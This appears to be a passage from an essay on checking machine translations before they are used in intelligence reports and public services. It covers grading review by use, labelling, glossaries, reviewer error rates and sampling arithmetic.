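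No public Pentagon-wide rule appears to set out how to verify AI output before it goes into an intelligence report. The closest was a White House framework of October 2024, which barred national security agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without a warning telling readers so. The Trump administration ordered a review of its predecessor's AI policies three months later, so the ban may no longer have applied when the false report about the Chinese ship circulated in 2026. If it did apply, it would have required a warning on the report but not a check of the cargo.

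Written rules are even scarcer in other public services. In March 2024 and May 2025, Wang searched Google for guidelines on using AI translation and found almost none, although such searches would miss internal rules. In a UK survey Wang cites, at least a third of 2,520 public service professionals had used machine translation at work, over half of them on personal devices. A US immigration service manual, reported on in 2019, called pasting text into online tools "the most efficient approach" and left officers to decide whether to ask for a human translator, which is hard to judge if they can't read the text.

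### Matching the check to the use

A workable scheme would base how closely linguists check a text on what depends on it, because checking everything equally would waste their time on documents that nobody will use.

| Use | What depends on the text | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Whether anyone reads further | Show two different translations, and have linguists sample the rejected documents. |
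| Background reading | An analyst's general understanding | Label the text as unchecked, and send anything surprising to a linguist. |
| Quotation | A statement in a finished report | A language-enabled analyst reads the passage and its surroundings in the source text. |
| Grounds for action | An arrest, a protest or a strike | A second linguist also reads the source text, without seeing the first translation. |

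Suppose an intercepted message in Dari means "Karim told us the trucks will not leave Kunduz before Thursday", and the software translates it as "Karim's trucks will leave Kunduz on Thursday." The error does no harm in triage, because either version is worth a closer look. An analyst reading for background would learn that someone is moving trucks but would wrongly associate them with Karim.

Quoting the machine's version of the message would put two false statements in a report. The original doesn't identify Karim as the trucks' owner, and it gives Thursday as the earliest day they could leave, not the departure date. Police planning to stop the trucks might wait on the wrong day and then arrest Karim as the owner, so the last grade needs a second reader. A specialist should also review the text if the action depends on more than language, as it did with the Chinese ship's cargo.

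A translation or summary may be put to a new use after it has been checked. A text that an analyst read for background in March may be quoted in April and become grounds for action in May, by which time everyone may assume that somebody checked it earlier. The text therefore has to be checked again for each new use, even if it hasn't changed.

### What to check first

A linguist with only a few minutes to check a translation should start with names, numbers, negations and who said what. A short message contains only a few of these, and an error in any of them can change or reverse the meaning even though the English still reads smoothly. Hedges and graded verbs such as "regrets" come next, and style can wait unless the text is for publication.

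A linguist who reads the English first tends to find that meaning in the source text. It is safer to list the key items in the source text first and then look for each one in the English, which exposes omissions. Checking the English against the source text exposes additions. For the Dari message, the list of key items would be "Karim (speaker)", "not before" and "Thursday", and the software's version fails on two of the three.

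Checking numbers takes more than comparing digits. An Iranian letter dated 15 Mehr 1405 is from 7 October 2026, and a translation that leaves the date unconverted is correct but easy to misfile. Units cause similar trouble. Software can save the linguist some searching by listing every figure in both texts and flagging mismatches, but it will probably raise false alarms whenever a translator correctly converts a date or writes "a dozen" for 12.

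Names are hard to check because one name can have several correct spellings, such as "Kunduz" and "Qunduz" for the same city, and different people can share a name. A linguist can confirm that the name in a message is Karim, but identifying which Karim it refers to requires the case file, which the analyst usually knows better than the linguist does.

### Keeping the source text and the label

The source text needs to stay attached to every sentence taken from it. Besides the original words of each quotation, a report could record the translation system and version, the date, who checked the passage and what they checked. Without the original, a later reviewer can only judge whether the English sounds right. The NSA's historian had this problem because the original Vietnamese text from 1964 was not available.

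Labels should describe the check, because "machine translation" alone doesn't tell a reader whether anyone has looked at it. Three would cover most cases:

- Machine translation, unchecked.
- Machine translation; names, numbers, negations and speakers checked by a linguist.
- Full translation, checked against the source text.

A warning label is safest inside the sentence itself. "According to an unchecked machine translation, Karim's trucks will leave on Thursday" is clumsy, but the warning stays with the claim when someone pastes the sentence into another document. If nine in ten documents a commander reads say "AI-assisted", the commander will stop noticing the words, so it makes sense to keep the most prominent warning for unchecked text.

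### What reviewers miss

The AI safety specialist Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, argues that a human check "is not always a meaningful mitigation" because nobody can sift through thousands of data points to see whether a model's conclusion from them is wrong. This is a strong argument against having one person approve a digest of a thousand articles, but a much weaker one against having them check a single quoted sentence that links to its source passage.

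Even skilled reviewers miss errors in a single passage. Yamada (2019), in *The Impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by Student Translators*, found that students made fewer changes to neural output than to the output of Google's older statistical system but corrected a smaller share of its errors. Yamada attributed the missed errors to their resemblance to human ones, which makes them harder to see. The participants were students, not professionals, and the software is old, but current systems produce even more fluent drafts.

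In a study by Popov and colleagues, one expert linguist marked 65% of the severe errors that another had marked, which gives a rough estimate of how many a professional reviewer catches. If a reviewer does catch 65%, a second reviewer with the same skill and independent judgment raises the share to 1 − 0.35², or about 88%. The true gain is probably smaller because both will find the same errors difficult. Experts may also sometimes disagree about what counts as severe, in which case 65% understates how many they catch.

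To keep the review independent, the second reader also shouldn't see the first translation. A reader asked to approve a colleague's finished version mostly confirms it, particularly if the colleague is senior. A fresh reading of the original takes longer, but reviewers can then check the passages where the two readings differ.

Post-editing, or correcting a machine draft, usually takes less time than translating from scratch, though the saving varies a lot. *Post-editing Productivity with Neural Machine Translation* (Läubli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2019) compared professional translators working on financial texts with and without a neural draft. With the draft they were about 60% faster from German into French and 9% faster from German into Italian, at equal or slightly better quality. These were well-resourced European languages, and the translators already had stored translations and term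 lists. A bad draft of a Pashto phone call could easily take longer to fix than translating the call from scratch, because the linguist has to work out what the machine did before correcting it.

When a message could lead to action, starting from a machine draft may be a mistake even if it saves time. Reviewers save time largely by accepting sentences that look right, and a plausible but wrong sentence can do the most damage in such a message.

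### Fixed glossaries

A glossary fixes the translation of chosen terms in advance, so reviewers don't have to settle the same question in every document. Diamandopolis gives an example of why intelligence work needs one. An English article about Russia's seizure of Crimea used "cryptooperation" for an operation by soldiers without insignia. SYSTRAN, one of six free tools that translated it into Romanian, rendered the term as "encryption". The sentence was still grammatical, and a reader without the English text could have concluded that the soldiers were hiding their messages rather than their nationality.

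The WMT conference tests how well systems follow glossaries. WMT's organizers wrote that translating terminology-heavy texts is "still far from saturation". In the main 2026 track, systems translated documents of about 2,000 words from English into Polish and from Spanish into Basque, on subjects such as engineering and medicine. They did so once without a glossary, once with the right glossary, and once with a list of ordinary words drawn at random from the texts. Comparing the two lists was meant to show whether specialist terms help more than any extra vocabulary would.

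*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) reports that, in the official results, the best system with the right glossary used the prescribed term 95.7% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the human reference translations. In Polish, five of the eight best systems scored above the human reference. The human translators probably varied their wording where the glossary allowed only one form, so a perfect score doesn't necessarily mean the best translation.

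Charkiewicz and colleagues subtitled the organizers' findings *The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them*, according to the programme on Machine Translate. Liao and Melero's system shows how finding a term can fail. It cuts each document into pieces of roughly 500 words and gives the model only the glossary entries that occur in that piece, because a long glossary dilutes the model's attention. If the software doesn't recognize an inflected form of a term, the model never receives the entry. In Turkish, for example, the dictionary form *kınamak* means "to condemn", but a ministry's statement will have *kınıyoruz*, "we condemn". Software that reduces words to their dictionary forms should catch this in Turkish, but may well fail in a language with fewer tools.

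A reviewer can catch missed glossary terms if the software lists the entries it used. If the list for a protest note includes none of the verbs the ministry uses to signal how strongly it objects, the reviewer should check the translation again.

Editing for fluency can also remove the translations a glossary requires. The Polish test glossary gave "boot lid" and "trunk lid" the same translation, so "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" had to become the same phrase twice. When Liao and Melero had their model edit its weaker passages, it tended to vary the wording, and the scoring software, CometKiwi, rated the variation 0.13 higher. They therefore accepted an edit only if it raised that score without lowering the number of correct terms.

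Varying word choice for style can mislead readers of diplomatic text. If a glossary translates two foreign verbs as "condemns" and an editor changes the second to "denounces" to avoid repetition, an analyst comparing the statements would see a difference in strength that came from the editor. A ministry's glossary should give each verb that signals a degree of strength its own English equivalent where it can, and editors should leave repetitions alone.

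Most glossary tests are also too easy. Liao and Melero found that in nearly half of their training examples the model would have chosen the prescribed term anyway. Training only on examples where the model's own choice contradicted the glossary raised accuracy from 78.7% to 89.9% with the same amount of data. An agency could likewise test a system on terms where its default choice differs from the agency's policy. For example, if a system writes "Bakhmut" by default, testing whether it follows the glossary requires a text that calls for "Artyomovsk".

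Names change more often than translation models are updated. *GLOSS-MT* (2026), a system for low-resource languages such as Twi, spoken in Ghana, uses a large dictionary that the operator can edit, and it inserts the prescribed translation into the source sentence before the model translates it. The older method forces the term into the output as the model writes, which guarantees that the term appears but is slow and handles word endings badly. With an editable dictionary, a linguist who learns a new commander's name could add it for everyone the same day. A wrong entry would spread just as fast, so someone has to approve changes.

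### Is review too slow for war?

The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay argues that post-editing is far too slow for a military campaign because machine translations need as many as three corrections per sentence. But three is the essay's upper figure, and the essay doesn't say which languages or systems it applies to. Many corrections in ordinary post-editing also concern style, which doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to stop a truck.

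Reviewing every machine-translated passage is impractical, but reviewing the ones that reports quote or act on can be manageable. Suppose a headquarters receives 5,000 passages a day and a linguist needs five minutes to check the key items in each. Checking them all would take about 417 hours, or 52 linguists on eight-hour shifts. If reports quote or act on 2% of the passages, checking those 100 would take a little over eight hours, about a day's work for one linguist. Ten languages would need at least ten linguists, so the constraint is usually having a linguist on duty who knows the language.

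If a translated message suggests that rockets are about to hit a base, people should take shelter immediately and check the translation afterwards, since a false alarm does little harm. The same message is a poor basis for firing on a village until someone who knows the language has read it. The need to act quickly should therefore carry the most weight when the action is easy to reverse, and a commander who does something irreversible on an unchecked translation should have to record a reason.

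Urgency is often overstated, too. In the ship case that Lillis and Cohen reported, officials found time to look more closely before the interception. In the Gulf of Tonkin case, the commander at sea asked within hours for a complete evaluation, and nothing that happened in those hours required an immediate air strike.

### Linguists make mistakes too

Another objection is that human linguists are also unreliable. The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay argues for more of them but provides some evidence of this problem. In Vietnam, local interpreters altered translations to avoid upsetting their American employers. American officers in Iraq were warned that their interpreters might have an "agenda". Native speakers with family abroad often can't get security clearance, which is one reason Ukrainians have had trouble getting work translating American military manuals. The essay also quotes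 an American veteran who says many military linguists fail their annual retests.

These are real problems, but most concern interpreters in live conversations. If an interpreter changes an answer during an unrecorded interrogation, the original words are lost. A linguist who checks an intercept works from a text or recording that stays on file, so a second linguist can repeat the work, and anyone who slants the translation risks being caught.

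Machine translation is useful as a check on human linguists because it has no personal motive to distort a text, although its errors can lean one way. If a linguist's version and two independent machine versions disagree about a name or a negation, a third person can check that sentence. A local interpreter and a neural network make mistakes for different reasons and will rarely make the same one, so the comparison should catch many deliberate changes as well as slips. It would work least well for languages that machines translate badly, because the versions would disagree constantly.

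The essay's wartime example of machine failure comes from Bosnia in the 1990s, when the software was very different, so it doesn't help much in deciding between people and machines now. It makes more sense to test both the same way. An agency that samples its machine translations could also sample its linguists' work to learn which makes more serious errors on its own material.

### How many passages to check

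Sampling suits the large volume of text that no linguist will otherwise read. The arithmetic begins with the chance that a sample contains no errors at all. If a share p of all passages has a serious error, and a linguist checks n passages chosen at random, then

chance of finding none = (1 − p)ⁿ

If reviewers check 300 passages and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, because at a 1% rate the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate just below 1% would still mean up to about 50 serious errors in every 5,000 passages. For other sample sizes with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of passages checked.

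The limit rises quickly once the sample contains errors.

| Serious errors found in 300 passages | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in every 5,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 80 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 105 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 175 |

At five minutes each, checking 300 passages takes 25 hours, or about three working days. Showing that the serious error rate is below 0.1% requires checking about 3,000 passages and finding no serious errors, which takes 250 hours. Few agencies could spare that much reviewer time for every language, so claims that a tool makes serious errors in fewer than one in a thousand passages deserve some suspicion unless the sample was very large.

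The calculation assumes that the linguist notices every serious error in the sample. If reviewers catch only 65% of them, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of about 1.5%, or 76 errors in 5,000 passages. Having two linguists read the sample separately would catch more of the errors, and comparing their results would give the agency its own estimate of the share one reviewer misses.

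The sample also has to be random. Linguists can find and correct more errors per hour by checking only the passages that quality-estimation software has flagged, but they can't use those results to estimate the errors in the rest. A low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one category. Suppose 4,500 of the 5,000 passages are official statements and 500 are phone intercepts. A random sample of 300 will include about 30 intercepts, and if all 30 are clean, the error rate for intercepts could still be as high as 9.5%, or roughly 48 of the 500. An agency that cares mostly about the intercepts should draw 300 from them.

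The same method can be applied to documents that analysts marked NTR, which otherwise get no further review. If analysts reject 8,000 documents in a month and linguists find three relevant ones in a random sample of 300, the best estimate is that the analysts missed about 80. The plausible range is wide, from about 16 to 230, but without the sample the agency would have no estimate. The agency could repeat the exercise after changing translation models to see whether the number had risen, though with samples this small it would take an increase from three to about a dozen to be convincing.
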